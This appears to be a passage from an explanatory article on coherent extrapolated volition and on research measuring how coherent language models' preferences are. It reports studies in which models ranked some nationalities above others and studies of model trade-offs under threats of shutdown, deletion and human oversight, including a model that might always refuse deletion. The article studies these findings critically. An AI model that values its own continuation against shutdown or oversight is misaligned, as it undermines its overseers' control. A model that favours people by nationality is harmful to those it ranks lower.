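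The proposal doesn't rely on coherence alone, because the system would need accurate information about actual people. A set of predicted wishes could be perfectly coherent and still not be what anyone would want. Even with perfect information, the designers would have to make several choices that affect the result:

- They have to decide who counts. Including only adults alive today could give a different answer from including children, future people or animals.
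- They have to decide how to improve people. More knowledge would correct Fred's mistake, but making people more like the people they wish they were could make a man who wishes he were less squeamish more cruel. If people's reactions to an argument depend on what they heard before it, the order of the arguments also matters.
- They have to decide how much people should influence one another. Growing up further together might bring out values that they already share, but it might also spread the values of the most persuasive. Agreement produced in this way would be like testimony from witnesses who have talked to each other.
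- They have to decide how much agreement is enough. Yudkowsky suggested that a strong, clear preference held by 10 percent of humanity might outweigh a weak, muddled one held by 60 percent, and that blocking something should be easier than approving it.

The designers could ask the idealised people to make these choices, but would first need a method for idealising them. If people idealised by a particular method then chose that same method, their choice would be no more reassuring than David Lewis's fortune-teller.

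The proposal's main problems, according to LessWrong, include the enormous difficulty of building such a system and the possibility that human values don't converge. Baumgaertner and Lassiter's model somewhat supports the worry about convergence, though its agents are much simpler than people. Yudkowsky considered the proposal obsolete almost as soon as he published it. He thought he had confused a way of starting the process with a description of a good world to live in.

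### Preferences in language models

Researchers have also measured how coherent the preferences of language models are. For *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mantas Mazeika and colleagues asked models to choose between pairs of outcomes, then tested whether a single utility function could explain the choices. Their statistical model gives each outcome an average utility μ and a variance σ², and predicts that the language model will choose x over y with probability

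Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which converts the difference into a probability. If the averages are 1 and 0 and both variances are 1, the predicted probability is 0.76. The better a single set of averages and variances predicts all the choices, the more coherent the preferences are in this sense.

Mazeika and colleagues found that models' preferences become more coherent as the models become more capable. Some of these preferences are objectionable. For example, models valued people of some nationalities above others, which their developers hadn't intended. If coherence alone could justify values, this ranking would become better justified as models improved. The researchers instead judge the ranking by their own values, and so treat it as a reason to find ways of changing models' values. A model's coherent values can also be good, as they mostly seem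 to have been in the assistant that Wen and colleagues trained without human labels, but in such cases the model probably learned them from people.

The measurements may also exaggerate how coherent the preferences are. If a model always chooses the first option, averaging over both orders makes it look indifferent, and a utility function can easily fit indifference. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) tested 30 models on choices between short-term and long-term rewards. Most were nearly always consistent when the labels changed from "a" and "b" to "x" and "y", at least for the time spans used as reference points. For several families of models, choices at other time spans were less consistent and depended more on the order of the options. Describing the situation differently changed some models' choices by more than 20 percentage points and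 hardly affected others.

Wording can strongly affect a model's choices. *Framing Effects in Independent-Agent Large Language Models* (2026) tested 82 models on a vote in which individual and group interests conflicted, with 20 trials for each of two logically equivalent descriptions. The models chose option B in 4.3 percent of responses to one description and 68.8 percent to the other. No utility function that depends only on the outcomes can explain this difference. A model could still appear very coherent in a study that used only one of the descriptions.

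In *Beyond Mimicry*, Mikaelson, Shiller and Clatterbuck (2025) tested eight models for trade-offs in scenarios involving threats such as shutdown, deletion, human oversight and loss of computing power. They varied the intensity of each scenario, across 48 combinations of model and scenario type. Intensity had a statistically significant relationship with the choices in 23 combinations, but only five met the researchers' standard for meaningful coherence. In 26, they could detect no trade-off at all. Some of these models could still be coherent, since a model that always refused deletion would have a consistent preference and show no trade-off. But the researchers also found unstable switching between choices in nearly half of the combinations, which is harder to explain as a consistent preference.

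A model's coherent answers about its preferences may also have little connection with what it does. *Alignment Revisited* (2025) compares the principles models state with the choices they make in specific situations, such as decisions about risk or fairness. Zhou (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested the connection more directly by offering models outcomes they had ranked highly in return for better work. No model did better work on any task for these outcomes than for outcomes it had ranked low or for no reward.

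The models may not have believed that anyone would deliver the rewards, which would explain the result even if they cared about the rewards. They may also have judged one outcome better than another without being motivated to bring it about. Zhou concludes that coherent choices between pairs of outcomes aren't evidence that the same preferences affect a model's behaviour in other settings. If so, a model that consistently ranks nationalities in a questionnaire might not treat people differently by nationality in its work, and a model that gives admirable answers might not act on them.
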